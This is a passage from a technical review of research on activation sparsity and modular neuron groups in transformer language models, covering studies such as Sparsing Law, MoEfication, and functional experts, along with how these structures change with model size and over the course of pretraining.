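One control experiment bears on modularity. It converted a single GPT checkpoint into mixtures of experts with different neuron groupings, then measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss (lower is better). Perplexity rose from 18.4 for the dense model to 20.4 with groups based on the weights and to 3,533 with random groups. The neurons that a token needs are therefore concentrated in a few groups, which can be found from the weights alone. However, the model chooses experts by comparing the token's vector with each group's average input weights. Random groups have similar averages, which makes this choice uninformative, so the gap between random and weight-based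 groups exaggerates how much depends on the grouping itself.

### Sparsity as a function of training data

*Sparsing Law* gives a formula for the slow part of the curve. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters excluding embeddings, once with ReLU and once with SiLU, all with gated feed-forward layers. They used each neuron's full contribution to the layer's output, $n_i$, which is its activation (including the gate) times its output weights. They chose this measure because it works for both activation functions and, unlike a cutoff on activations, accounts for the output weights.

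In each layer, they drop the set $\mathcal D$ of neurons whose contribution is shorter than a threshold $\epsilon$, and compute the relative error

$$\mathrm{CETT}=\frac{\left\|\sum_{i\in\mathcal D}n_i\right\|_2}{\|\mathrm{FFN}(x)\|_2},\qquad \mathcal D=\{i:\|n_i\|_2<\epsilon\}$$

Each layer gets its own threshold, chosen so that the error is the same in all layers. The researchers then raise this shared error until perplexity on held-out text is 1% higher than that of the full model. The model's sparsity is the share of neurons they can drop at that point. They call this measure CETT-PPL-1%, where CETT stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". At any given sparsity, setting thresholds this way raised perplexity less than keeping a fixed number of neurons per layer or applying one cutoff everywhere. Dropping neurons up to the 1% limit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.2 points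 on common-sense tasks and 0.3 on reading comprehension. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, there were 61% fewer active neurons by this measure than by a count of nonzero activations, so most of the nonzero neurons contributed very little.

Let $A$ be the share of active neurons and $D$ the training data so far, in billions of tokens. The fitted curves are

$$A_{\mathrm{ReLU}}(D)=e^{-cD^{\alpha}+b}+A_0,\qquad A_{\mathrm{SiLU}}(D)=A_0-\frac{c}{D^{\alpha}}$$

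where $b$, $c$, $\alpha$ and $A_0$ are constants fitted separately for each model. The constants $c$ and $\alpha$ are positive, so both curves approach the limit $A_0$, the ReLU curve from above and the SiLU curve from below. For the smallest ReLU model, the formula gives 10.2% active neurons after 1 billion tokens, 7.9% after 10 billion and 6.7% after 100 billion, with a limit of 6.1%. Changes this small fit easily within the fluctuations around 0.9 that Zhang, Xiao and colleagues saw. The smallest SiLU model goes from 37.5% after 10 billion tokens to 39.8% after 100 billion, with a limit of 40.9%.

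The curves are less reliable for early training than for late training. The researchers left out the first steps, when the learning rate is still rising, and chose the shared error using the last five checkpoints. For an early checkpoint, the curves show the share of neurons that can be dropped at that fixed error, but dropping them may raise perplexity by more or less than 1%.

The loss flattened well before sparsity did. The researchers suggest that sparsity could therefore show how specialised neurons have become when the loss no longer changes much. But Li and colleagues found that sparsity also rises in networks trained on random labels, so rising sparsity alone doesn't show that neurons are specialising.

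Sparsity also depends on a model's shape. The researchers trained the smallest ReLU model in nine versions with different ratios of width (the model dimension) to depth (the number of layers). The limiting share of active neurons rose linearly until the ratio reached about 114, then stayed around 8%. Narrow, deep models were sparser, but the narrowest predicted text noticeably worse. When comparing model sizes, the researchers kept the ratio between 48 and 56 and gave every layer 2.5 times as many neurons as the model dimension.

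### Size, tokens and tokens per parameter

The table gives the percentage of active neurons from the fitted curves at the limit, after 100 billion tokens for every model, and after 100 tokens per parameter (10 billion for the smallest model, 240 billion for the largest). The researchers trained the 2.4-billion-parameter ReLU model later, on nearly 800 billion tokens, to check whether their findings held at a larger size.

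| Parameters | ReLU, limit | ReLU, 100B tokens | ReLU, 100 per parameter | SiLU, limit | SiLU, 100B tokens | SiLU, 100 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1B | 6.1 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 40.9 | 39.8 | 37.5 |
| 0.2B | 6.7 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 39.0 | 38.6 | 37.3 |
| 0.4B | 6.9 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 38.5 | 38.1 | 37.6 |
| 0.8B | 7.2 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 38.3 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| 1.2B | 7.8 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 38.2 | 37.6 | 37.7 |
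| 2.4B | 6.5 | 9.1 | 8.1 | – | – | – |

The sparsity limit changes little with model size. From 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, it rises by 1.7 points in the ReLU models and falls by 2.7 points in the SiLU models. The 2.4-billion-parameter ReLU model does not continue the rise, and its limit is within the range of the smaller models.

Smaller models reach their limits on less text. After 100 billion tokens, the smallest ReLU model is 0.6 points from its limit and the largest is 2.6 points away. To explain this, the researchers compared models of different sizes and found that most of the 71,549 vocabulary tokens they checked activated a similar share of neurons in every model. The distribution of how often neurons activate was also similar, except in the first and last layers. From this, they assume that each function takes up the same fraction of neurons at every size. Under that assumption,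 the number of ways to assign neurons to functions grows exponentially with layer width, and they argue that a larger model needs more training to settle on one assignment.

Neither step necessarily holds. Two models can have the same activation frequencies but divide functions between their neurons differently, and the number of possible arrangements doesn't determine how long gradient descent takes to reach one. A simpler explanation is that, after the same number of training tokens, a larger model has seen fewer tokens per parameter. At 100 tokens per parameter, the ReLU curves are between 1.2 and 1.7 points from their limits, with no trend by model size, and the SiLU models have nearly identical shares of active neurons, from 37.3% to 37.7%. The researchers also point out that the curve of sparsity against training data is much steeper for small models. But if sparsity depended only on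 tokens per parameter, a model with a tenth of the parameters would have a curve ten times as steep at the same number of tokens per parameter.

This matters for suites like Pythia, in which every model size trains on the same number of tokens. In that case, whether activation sparsity rises or falls with model size depends on the activation function. In the table, at 100 billion tokens, larger ReLU models activate a larger share of their neurons, while larger SiLU models activate a smaller share. At equal tokens per parameter, the ReLU trend is weaker and the SiLU trend disappears. The differences are only a few percentage points and come from fitted curves, so the general pattern is better supported than any exact figure.

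### Does this contradict the evidence that larger models are sparser?

Li and colleagues' T5 results conflict less with those in *Sparsing Law* than they seem to, because the two studies widened their models differently. Li and colleagues found that a smaller share of neurons was active when they widened the feed-forward layers without lengthening the token's vector. In *Sparsing Law*, the layers and the vector grow in proportion, and the active share barely changes. Deeper models were sparser in both studies.

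Gemma 3 is harder to reconcile with the SiLU models. Szatkowski and colleagues report that its critical sparsity rose by 24 points between 1 and 27 billion parameters. Critical sparsity also rises with size in the SiLU models, but by only 2.7 points, almost all of it below 0.4 billion parameters. Model shape can't explain the gap, because the ratio of neurons per layer to number of layers rises from about 270 in the smallest Gemma to about 350 in the largest. By the width-to-depth result, this should make the larger models less sparse, if it has any effect.

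Different measures could explain part of the difference between the results. Critical sparsity tends to be higher when the test questions are easy for the model. A 1% rise in perplexity, by contrast, is the same increase in loss, about 0.01, at every model size, so it allows a fairer comparison, though it still depends on the text used. Gemma's models may also have trained on different amounts or mixtures of data relative to their size. The experiments stop at 2.4 billion parameters, so an effect could still appear only in larger models. Over the 24-fold range tested, size alone changed sparsity by a few points at most when shape, data and measure were the same.

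### Spreading the work over a whole dataset

Sparsity describes a single token at a time. One can also ask how evenly the neurons share the work over many texts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, measured this in OLMo, an open family of models with published checkpoints, at 1 and 7 billion parameters. For each layer $l$, they average the absolute activation of each neuron over all the tokens in a dataset, giving $\bar c_i^{\,l}$. They then turn these averages into shares and compute their entropy:

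$$\mathcal H=-\sum_l\sum_i p_i^l\log p_i^l,\qquad p_i^l=\frac{\bar c_i^{\,l}}{\sum_k \bar c_k^{\,l}}$$

They call this quantity knowledge entropy. It is highest when every neuron in a layer has the same average activation and falls as activity concentrates on fewer neurons. Measured on 2,000 documents from the training data, it fell steadily in every layer of both models during pretraining, and most in the last layer. It also fell in Pythia 1.4B.

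The fall is consistent but small. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the values lie between 143.3 and 143.9 at every checkpoint on three collections of text. The model has 16 layers of 8,192 neurons, so the highest possible value is $16\ln 8192\approx144.2$. If the change were the same in every layer, it would be at most a drop from about 8,050 to 7,750 equally active neurons per layer. Averaged over enough text, nearly all neurons are still active at the end of training.

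Knowledge entropy can fall without sparsity rising. Suppose each token activates one of four neurons and all four are used equally often. Sparsity is 75% and entropy is at its maximum of $\ln 4$. If every token later activates the same two neurons, sparsity falls to 50% and entropy falls to $\ln 2$. In this way, knowledge entropy could fall in OLMo, whose layers use SwiGLU, while the SiLU models in *Sparsing Law* became slightly less sparse. This kind of concentration would make a model less modular, because neurons that are active on everything increase the overlap between the sets used for different abilities. Specialized neurons that are used equally often would keep the entropy high.

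To study how learning changes, Kim and colleagues took checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and trained them further on about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts, mixed with passages about invented people and things. They measured acquisition, the relative improvement in the model's predictions about the invented facts, and forgetting, the relative drop in its average score on six existing benchmarks. For the 1-billion-parameter model, acquisition fell from 25.2% at step 118,000 to 18.8% at step 738,000, and forgetting rose from 10.5% to 19.5%. Knowledge entropy correlated with acquisition at 0.94 and with forgetting at −0.96.

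Any quantity that changes steadily during training would produce correlations like these, so the researchers also intervened. In the final checkpoint, they scaled up the input weights of the less active half of the neurons until their average activation matched the layer's mean. This improved both acquisition and retention, while setting the average activation to half the mean made both worse. They attribute this to the gradient for a neuron's output weights, which is proportional to the neuron's activation, so training keeps overwriting the neurons that are already most active. But the altered model still learned less well than a mid-training checkpoint with a similar entropy, so entropy accounts for at most part of the decline.

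The result also depends on the learning rate. At a quarter of the original rate, acquisition no longer declined between the early checkpoint (21.6%) and the last (22.6%), but forgetting still rose from 2.4% to 7.3%. The rise in forgetting is more relevant to removing abilities, because many removal methods retrain the finished model. The same retraining damaged other abilities more at the end of pretraining than earlier on. The 7-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, but we can't tell from these two sizes how entropy depends on size, because entropy is summed over layers and a deeper model has more of them.

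### Does sparsity produce functional modules?

The rise in sparsity could cause modularity or only accompany it. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, tested this in networks small enough to control. Their main network has three layers of 300 ReLU units and simultaneously computes five functions of two seven-digit binary inputs, $a$ and $b$, including $a+b$, $ab$ and $a(a+b)$. They add an L1 penalty that drives many weights to zero, so "sparsity" here means few connections rather than few active neurons.

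The researchers measured how much removing each weight changes each output. From the top quarter of weights for each function, they computed a score between 0 and 1 that is high when a weight mainly affects one function. Without the penalty, the median score reached only 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 in the three layers after 5,000 passes through the data. With a strong penalty, it rose in the deepest layer from 0.52 after 1,000 passes to 0.88 after 5,000, while the first layer remained largely shared. Keeping only the weights selected for one function preserved that function better than the others. The same test also succeeded in a tiny two-block transformer. An L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, produced less specialisation in the deeper layers.

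This is good evidence that a pressure towards few connections can create functional modules in a small network, but it applies only weakly to language models. The five functions are known in advance and have separate outputs, which favours specialisation in the layers near the end, whereas a language model expresses all its abilities through the same vocabulary. Ordinary pretraining also has no L1 penalty. The models in *Sparsing Law* were trained with weight decay, which shrinks weights much as an L2 penalty does, and their activations still became sparse. Shi and colleagues list larger models among the cases still to test. The closest experiment in a language model would be to train with and without a penalty on activations, as Cetin and colleagues did, and then ablate neurons to test whether the penalised model's abilities are easier to separate.

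## Do neurons form expert-like groups, and does model size sharpen them?

Neurons in dense language models form groups that tend to be active together, and neurons that serve the same function are concentrated in a few of these groups more often than expected by chance. It is much less clear whether the groups get sharper as models grow. Of six studies that look for such groups, only two compare them across several sizes of the same model family. In one, larger models could run on a smaller share of their groups, but sparsity alone could explain that. In the other, the groups were no more distinct in the largest model than in the smallest.

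### How MoEfication works

MoEfication divides each feed-forward layer of a trained model into equal groups of neurons and runs only some of the groups on each token. Zhang, Lin and colleagues developed it in *MoEfication* (2021), mainly to save computation. They tested it on T5 models with 60 million, 200 million, 700 million and 3 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on a task, such as SST-2 (classifying the sentiment of a sentence), MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) or RACE (answering reading-comprehension questions).

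The method starts by building a graph for each layer, with one node per neuron. The edge between neurons $n$ and $m$ has the weight

$$\text{co-activation}(n,m)=\sum_{x} h_n(x)\,h_m(x)\,\mathbb 1\big[h_n(x)>0,\ h_m(x)>0\big]$$

where $x$ runs over inputs from the task's training data, $h_n(x)$ is the input to neuron $n$'s ReLU function, and the last factor is 1 if both neurons are active and 0 otherwise. A graph-partitioning algorithm then divides the neurons into groups of 32 so that as little edge weight as possible crosses between groups. T5-Small, with 2,048 neurons per layer, gets 64 groups, and the 3-billion-parameter model gets 512.

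Suppose a layer has four neurons, A to D, and sees three inputs. The first activates A at 2 and B at 3, the second activates C at 1 and D at 4, and the third activates A, B and C at 1 each. The A–B edge has weight 7, C–D has 4, and A–C and B–C have 1 each. The best division into pairs is A with B and C with D, which cuts edges with a total weight of 2 out of 13.

Next, the researchers score each group for each token by summing the group's positive activations, and the model runs only the groups with the highest scores. Computing these scores exactly requires running the whole layer first, so it saves no computation, but it shows how well a perfect choice of groups would do. For practical use, the researchers train a small network, called a router, to predict the scores from the token's vector. Finally, they compare the reduced model's accuracy with the original's.

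The table gives the accuracy of the 700-million-parameter T5-Large when it runs 20% of its neurons per layer. It compares co-activation groups with random groups and with groups made by clustering the neurons' input weights.

| Groups | Choice of groups | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | – | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random | Exact scores | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Similar input weights | Exact scores | 95.5 | 88.8 | 80.9 |
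| Co-activation | Exact scores | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Random | Router | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Similar input weights | Router | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Co-activation | Router | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |

With exact scores, random groups do almost as well as co-activation groups, trailing by 0.4 points on SST-2, 1.8 on MNLI and 0.8 on RACE. Most of the remaining accuracy therefore comes from sparsity, not the grouping. T5-Large activates about 2.5% of its 4,096 neurons, or roughly 100, on an SST-2 input. If these were scattered at random over 128 groups, they would fall in about 70, but the model keeps only 26 groups. Its accuracy apparently depends on only the few largest activations, and choosing the highest-scoring groups tends to include them however the groups are made.

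The grouping matters more when a router must predict which groups a token needs. Co-activation groups then beat random ones by 1.3, 3.4 and 4.0 points. This is evidence of structure, since a router can predict a group's activity only if its neurons respond to something in common. Random groups did far worse in the GPT control experiment, but that experiment chose groups by their averaged input weights, without a trained router. Choosing random groups that way in T5-Large gave 90.3% on SST-2, 75.9% on MNLI and 56.7% on RACE, well below the router's results. Part of the damage from random grouping therefore depends on how the model chooses groups.

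None of this shows that the groups divide by ability, because the researchers built each graph from a single task's data. The groups might separate kinds of word within film reviews rather than abilities such as arithmetic and French. They also differ widely in how general they are. In T5-Small on SST-2, with 20% of groups running, some groups ran on more than 80% of inputs and others on fewer than 10%. Inputs that used the rare groups were much more alike than inputs from different groups, but for the popular groups there was hardly any difference.

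### Larger T5 models need a smaller share of their groups

All four sizes of T5 kept over 95% of their original accuracy while using 10% to 30% of their feed-forward parameters, and larger models needed a smaller share. On SST-2 and MNLI, the 3-billion-parameter model reached nearly 98% of its original accuracy with 10% of its neurons, while the 60-million-parameter model needed 30% to 40%. The trend across sizes was large in this comparison, which used one method.

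The trend could still come from sparsity. Before fine-tuning, the average share of active neurons fell from 4.2% in the smallest model to 2.9%, 2.2% and 1.5% in the larger ones. After fine-tuning on SST-2, it was 5.5% in the smallest and 2.5% in the largest. At those rates, a random group of 32 neurons would have no active neurons about 16% of the time in the smallest model and about 45% of the time in the largest. A larger model could therefore skip more groups even if its neurons were grouped at random.

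Sparsity may not explain everything. The largest model ran about four times as many neurons as were active, and the smallest ran five to seven times as many. This is consistent with tighter groups in larger models, but the largest model's router also chose among 512 groups instead of 64, which lets it fit each token more closely. Running random groups at every size would separate these explanations, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues report that comparison only for T5-Large. They also found that a T5-Small trained to imitate T5-Large had about the same sparsity as the ordinary T5-Small and kept its accuracy about as well, even though imitation raised its RACE score from 44.7% to 50.6%. In this one comparison, size mattered more than task performance.

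The method requires activations that are exactly zero, so the researchers converted BERT-Large from GELU to ReLU with brief extra pretraining. The converted model kept 97% of its accuracy with 30% to 40% of its neurons, more than a T5 of similar size would need.

### Do the groups correspond to functions?

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested whether neurons that are good at the same thing end up in the same group. They defined 576 "sub-functions", each a yes-or-no question about a text:

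- 529 semantic sub-functions, each of which is to tell apart two senses of one word
- 39 knowledge sub-functions, each of which is to recognise true statements of one kind of relation among altered ones
- 8 task sub-functions, taken from standard language-understanding datasets such as SST-2 and MNLI

They then measured how well each neuron alone predicts the answer to each question. They ranked the texts by the neuron's highest activation on any token. The neuron's predictivity is the average precision of this ranking, which is high if the texts with the answer "yes" come first. They also tried the reverse ranking and kept the better result, so predictivity runs from 0.5 (useless) to 1 (perfect).

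In each layer, the 1% of neurons with the highest predictivity count as the sub-function's neurons. If grouping had nothing to do with function, these neurons would be spread over the groups at random. The researchers add up, over all sub-functions of one kind, how many of these neurons fall in a group. They call the group a functional expert if a total that high would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The modularisation degree is the size of the excess:

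$$\text{degree}=\frac{r_i/n_E}{Mk/N}$$

Here $r_i$ is the number of selections in group $i$ (a neuron picked for three sub-functions counts three times), $n_E$ is the number of neurons in the group, $M$ is the number of sub-functions, $k$ is the number of neurons picked per sub-function, and $N$ is the number of neurons in the layer. Suppose a layer has 3,200 neurons in 16 groups, and 32 neurons are picked for each of the eight task sub-functions. That makes 256 selections, an average of 16 per group. A group with 52 of them has a degree of 3.25, and a group with all 256 would have a degree of 16.

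The study covers one T5 and one Switch Transformer, an MoE model similar to T5. Both have 16 groups per layer. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of groups that are functional experts, followed by their degree.

| Model | Groups | Semantics | Knowledge | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, random weights | Random | 1.6%, 0.26 | 0.1%, 0.03 | 0.1%, 0.02 |
| T5, trained | Random | 25.2%, 1.20 | 6.1%, 1.03 | 0.7%, 0.22 |
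| T5, trained | MoEfication | 33.8%, 2.00 | 21.4%, 2.69 | 12.0%, 3.28 |
| Switch, random weights | Random | 0.2%, 0.04 | 0.1%, 0.02 | 0.1%, 0.02 |
| Switch, trained | Random | 22.6%, 1.04 | 5.2%, 0.65 | 0.3%, 0.07 |
| Switch, trained | Its own experts | 35.4%, 1.49 | 26.0%, 1.56 | 21.9%, 1.60 |

MoEfication groups beat random groups on every measure, which is good evidence that neurons cluster by function in a dense model, but the margin varies. In the trained T5, a third of MoEfication groups pass the semantic test, compared with a quarter of random groups. Random groups pass so often because the test treats the sub-functions as independent, whereas in a trained model the same neurons rank highly for many sub-functions. Any group that happens to contain a few of these neurons gets a high total.

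The random groups' average task degree of 0.22 includes zeros for cases with no functional expert, so it doesn't mean that random groups hold a fifth of the expected number of neurons. If the researchers averaged layer by layer, the random groups' pass rate of 0.7% implies a functional expert in about one layer in nine, and that expert's degree would have to be about 2 to give an average of 0.22. The fairer comparison is then between degrees of 3.28 and roughly 2, along with pass rates of 12.0% and 0.7%.

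A second version of the test avoids the first problem by examining each sub-function separately. Random groups then passed 0.1% of the time, as expected from a threshold of one in a thousand. MoEfication groups in T5 passed 3.0% to 3.9% of the time and Switch Transformer's built-in experts passed 10.1% to 13.8% of the time, so the concentration is real in both models. It is more common in Switch Transformer but stronger where it occurs in T5, with degrees of 2.3 to 3.5 compared with about 2.0.

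Even so, the groups are far from cleanly separated. A degree of 3.28 means that a functional expert, with a sixteenth of the layer's neurons, holds only about a fifth of the task neurons. Sub-functions of different kinds overlapped less than those of the same kind, but some neurons ranked highly for both knowledge and tasks. The two researchers' measures of the groups also agree only because both depend on predictivity, which measures what a neuron's activation correlates with, not what the neuron does.

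### Importance is not selectivity

To test the groups causally, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues disturbed T5's neurons with random noise. This time they split each layer into 96 groups and ranked the groups by their summed predictivity for four tasks. Disturbing the top 10% of groups in the last four layers, about 3% of all groups in the model, cut average accuracy by nearly 30%, to about the level of random guessing. Disturbing the same number of individual neurons did less damage once the share disturbed exceeded 6%, even when the researchers ranked the neurons by the same summed predictivity. They conclude that neurons within a group cooperate.

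The experiment shows that a few groups are important, but not that they are selective. Accuracy also collapsed on five other tasks that were not used in the ranking. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the groups generalise, but it would also be expected if the top-ranked groups did some general job, such as turning the result of earlier layers into an answer. Ranking groups by a sum over several tasks favours groups of this kind. The study doesn't test whether a model with damaged task groups can still tell word senses apart or recognise true statements, or the reverse, so it can't show a double dissociation.

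Switch Transformer provides a weaker but more balanced test. The researchers restricted its routers to the functional experts for a task, or to the same number of non-functional ones, and fine-tuned the model on 128 examples. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 74.5% with functional experts, 72.8% with non-functional experts and 73.2% with no restriction. Functional experts did better than non-functional ones on all seven tasks, by 0.1 to 5.3 points. But compared with no restriction, excluding the functional experts lowered average accuracy by less than half a point and slightly raised accuracy on two tasks. The remaining experts could evidently do the tasks almost as well on average, at least after fine-tuning.

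The same study also followed these groups during pretraining, and found that the groups' rankings settle well before those of individual neurons.

### Groups in models with billions of parameters

Later studies looked for groups in larger models, mostly one size at a time. Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, grouped neurons with similar input weights and fine-tuned models while running only some of the groups. Their models included BERT-Large, GPT2-XL, Llama2-7B and Llama-30B. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, rose from 46.96% to 47.58% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 56.18% to 57.11% for the 30-billion-parameter one. These are single runs on models from different families, so the slightly larger gain in the larger model is weak evidence of an effect of size. In BERT-Large, the gain remained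 when the researchers merged the groups back into an ordinary layer after fine-tuning, and running only some groups after ordinary fine-tuning brought no gain. The grouping therefore helps during fine-tuning, and the gain isn't evidence that the finished model works in separate groups. When the researchers mapped groups to tasks, they again found a mixture, with one group used often on all eight tasks and another that mattered mainly for two.

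Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, compared two ways of grouping neurons in Mistral 7B. They divided the neurons in each layer into 128 groups by input weights. Separately, for each kind of text, they picked the neurons whose activity differed most from that on general text, and removed enough of them to lower next-token accuracy on that text by about 20%. These removals varied in how selective they were. Removing the biology neurons left accuracy at 78% of its original value on biology text and at 96% or more on all the other collections of text. Removing the philosophy neurons lowered accuracy to 78% of its original value on philosophy papers, but to 44% on the proceedings of the European Parliament.

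The groups matched these task neurons only partly, and better in the early and late layers than in the middle. The pattern of which kinds of text shared task neurons was already visible in an untrained version of the same model, though training reduced the overlap between unrelated texts. The pattern plausibly appears before training because similar texts contain similar words, and random weights respond similarly to similar inputs. Some of the grouping found in trained models may therefore reflect similarity in the text, and measuring how much requires a random-weight control.

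The best causal evidence at this scale comes from *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, which doesn't start from human categories. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts. For each prompt, they used gradients to estimate how much each neuron influenced the predicted next token, and kept the top five neurons in each layer. They then built a graph much like MoEfication's, but with edges between neurons that matter for the same prompts instead of neurons that are active together.

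They also corrected for how often each neuron appears in the top five. Two neurons that each appear there on 20% of a million prompts would appear together on about 40,000 by chance, so the graph only includes pairs that occur together much more often than their separate frequencies predict. MoEfication uses raw co-activation without this correction, which could help explain why some of its groups are so general. The communities in the corrected graph span several layers, vary in size and contain at most 128 neurons.

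Each community then had to pass three tests on new prompts. Removing its neurons had to change the prediction substantially, removing all the other neurons in the same layers had to leave it almost unchanged, and removing every neuron in those layers had to change it. The researchers always kept a few neurons that matter on more than 20% of prompts. One community has six neurons in six layers and makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Keeping these six and four of the always-kept neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, preserved most predictions after "an". Of the prompts on which the full community passed all the tests, 99.7% ended in "an", a selectivity that the T5 experiment couldn't show.

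The neurons in this community are redundant. Removing any one of the six hardly changed the prediction, but removing several did, so a researcher who ablates neurons one at a time could miss a group like this. Another community, which copies names from earlier in the text, failed when a single neuron was removed.

Communities accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. In a smaller run, the figure was 9.9%, compared with 2.9% when the researchers shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. Coverage may be low because many computations aren't confined to a few neurons, or because the method misses some that are, since it only looks at the last token of each prompt. Most communities also have narrow functions. When a language model sorted them by type, 42% completed common phrases and 20% suppressed particular words, while only 4% retrieved facts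 or did calculations. They are much narrower than modules for whole abilities such as biology or French. The researchers tested only one model size, so the results can't show whether size matters.

### One method on three sizes of Qwen

*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the only study that compares sizes of recent models. The researchers recorded the activity of every neuron in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on a varied set of instructions and questions. Their algorithm sorts neurons and texts together into a fixed number of modules, so that each module has its own neurons and texts. It moves one neuron or text at a time to the module that most improves a score, until no move helps.

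The score is the product of two quantities. Activation modularity is the average activity of neurons on texts in their own module:

$$\xi=\frac{\sum_k\sum_{u\in U_k,\,s\in S_k}A_{u,s}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|}$$

where $U_k$ and $S_k$ are the neurons and texts in module $k$, and $A_{u,s}$ is the activity of neuron $u$ on text $s$, scaled by how much that neuron usually varies. The other quantity, the balance score, is the harmonic mean of the module sizes $|U_k||S_k|$. It stops the algorithm from putting nearly everything in one module.

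The last two columns of the table show how accurately a simple classifier could predict the type of task in a text from the average activity of each module.

| Model | Neurons | $\xi$, 5 modules | $\xi$, 10 modules | $\xi$, 20 modules | Balance, 10 modules (millions) | Accuracy, 5 modules | Accuracy, 20 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 250,880 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 1.05 | 16.9 | 54% | 82% |
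| 3B | 396,288 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 1.11 | 26.5 | 56% | 81% |
| 7B | 530,432 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.01 | 35.9 | 60% | 82% |

The combined score with ten modules doubles from the smallest model to the largest. The increase comes entirely from the balance score, which is proportional to the number of neurons when modules are equally large. From 1.5B to 7B, the number of neurons grows by a factor of 2.11 and the balance score by 2.12. Activation modularity, which measures how distinct the modules are, is highest in the 3B model and lowest in the 7B model for every number of modules, and ordinary k-means clustering gives the same order. The 3B model has 36 layers and the other two have 28, so depth may matter more than the number of parameters.

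Classification accuracy may increase with model size when there are few modules. With five modules, it rises from 54% to 60% as models get larger, but with 20 the three models are level. Larger models might have sharper broad divisions, or their activity might carry more information about the task however the neurons are grouped. With k-means modules, the rise is smaller and less regular (48%, 47%, then 51%), which leaves both explanations open.

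The modules have recognisable themes, such as programming, mathematics and writing, and they split into narrower themes when the algorithm makes more modules. In the 3B model, for example, a programming module splits into one for analysing and debugging code and another for software and systems. But the algorithm must assign every neuron to exactly one module, so the modules look cleanly separated even where neurons serve several functions. Yu and colleagues also observed activity without disabling a module to see whether the matching ability failed.

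## When in pretraining do groups and circuits form?

Much of the structure whose timing researchers have measured forms early. In Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the attention heads behind several simple abilities appear within the first 3% of pretraining, after about the same number of tokens at every size. In a base-sized T5, groups of neurons with a recognisable function settle after about 15% of pretraining, by one measure. Individual heads and neurons keep changing roles long after that, and complex features continue to form until late in training. Some tasks share neurons even in a model with random weights, so training can't be responsible for all the structure in a finished model.

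### Do groups settle before individual neurons?

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) pretrained the base-sized versions of T5 and Switch Transformer from scratch to track how functional experts form. They trained each model for 200,000 steps on 40 gigabytes of web text and saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps. At each checkpoint they measured the proportion of groups that were functional experts and how concentrated a function's neurons were in them. Both measures rose quickly in the two models and then stayed fairly steady. In Switch Transformer the proportion fluctuated widely around step 20,000 and took longer to settle than in T5, even though Switch Transformer has experts by design. The researchers suspect that Switch Transformer is harder to train because experts that the router doesn't select get no gradient.

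The groups responsible for each sub-function could keep changing even if the proportion stays steady. The team therefore ranked the groups in each layer by their predictivity for each sub-function, where a group's predictivity is the average over its neurons. They computed Spearman's rank correlation between the rankings at consecutive checkpoints, which is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They did the same for individual neurons. The correlation reached 0.9 after about 15% of training (step 30,000) for groups and about 75% (step 150,000) for neurons. They conclude that pretraining works from coarse to fine, building the modular structure first and the functions of individual neurons later.

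One reason for doubt is that averages are less noisy than single neurons. T5-Base has 3,072 neurons per layer, so each of the 16 groups averages 192 of them. Suppose that neurons' predictivities have a stable variance $V_w$ within groups, that the groups' true averages differ with variance $V_b$, and that each checkpoint adds independent noise with variance $\tau^2$ to every neuron. With $n$ neurons per group, the correlations between two checkpoints are

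$$r_{\text{neuron}}=\frac{V_b+V_w}{V_b+V_w+\tau^2},\qquad r_{\text{group}}=\frac{V_b+V_w/n}{V_b+(V_w+\tau^2)/n}$$

If the groups are random, $V_b$ is zero and the correlations for groups and neurons are equal, because averaging shrinks the real differences between groups as much as it shrinks the noise. With $V_w=1$ and $\tau^2=0.5$, both are 0.67. If the groups differ slightly, with $V_b=0.05$, the correlation for groups rises to 0.95, while the correlation for neurons rises only to 0.68.

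Zhang, Zeng and colleagues ran random groups as a control, and their rankings settled more slowly than those of the real groups. Averaging alone therefore doesn't explain the early stability, so the real groups must already have differed in function by then. The gap between 15% and 75% is harder to interpret. In the example, nothing is learned between the two checkpoints, yet the group ranking looks settled and the neuron ranking doesn't. A weak grouping that appears early, with neurons that fluctuate around a fixed role, could produce the same gap.

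Another problem is that the researchers grouped T5's neurons by applying MoEfication to the last checkpoint and used those groups for all the earlier ones. If those groups have a stable ranking at step 30,000, neurons that will end up together already resemble one another, which is evidence of early structure. But this procedure can't detect groups that formed early and later broke up. The GPT experiment described earlier, which regrouped the neurons at every checkpoint, found that groups from distant checkpoints had little in common. Both results can be true if neurons drift between groups while the average function of a given set of neurons changes slowly.

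Switch Transformer avoids the hindsight problem because its groups exist before training, and its experts also settled before its neurons. But it is weak evidence about dense models, because the router sends each expert its own selection of tokens. Neurons in different experts therefore train on different tokens, while all the neurons in a dense layer train on the same ones.

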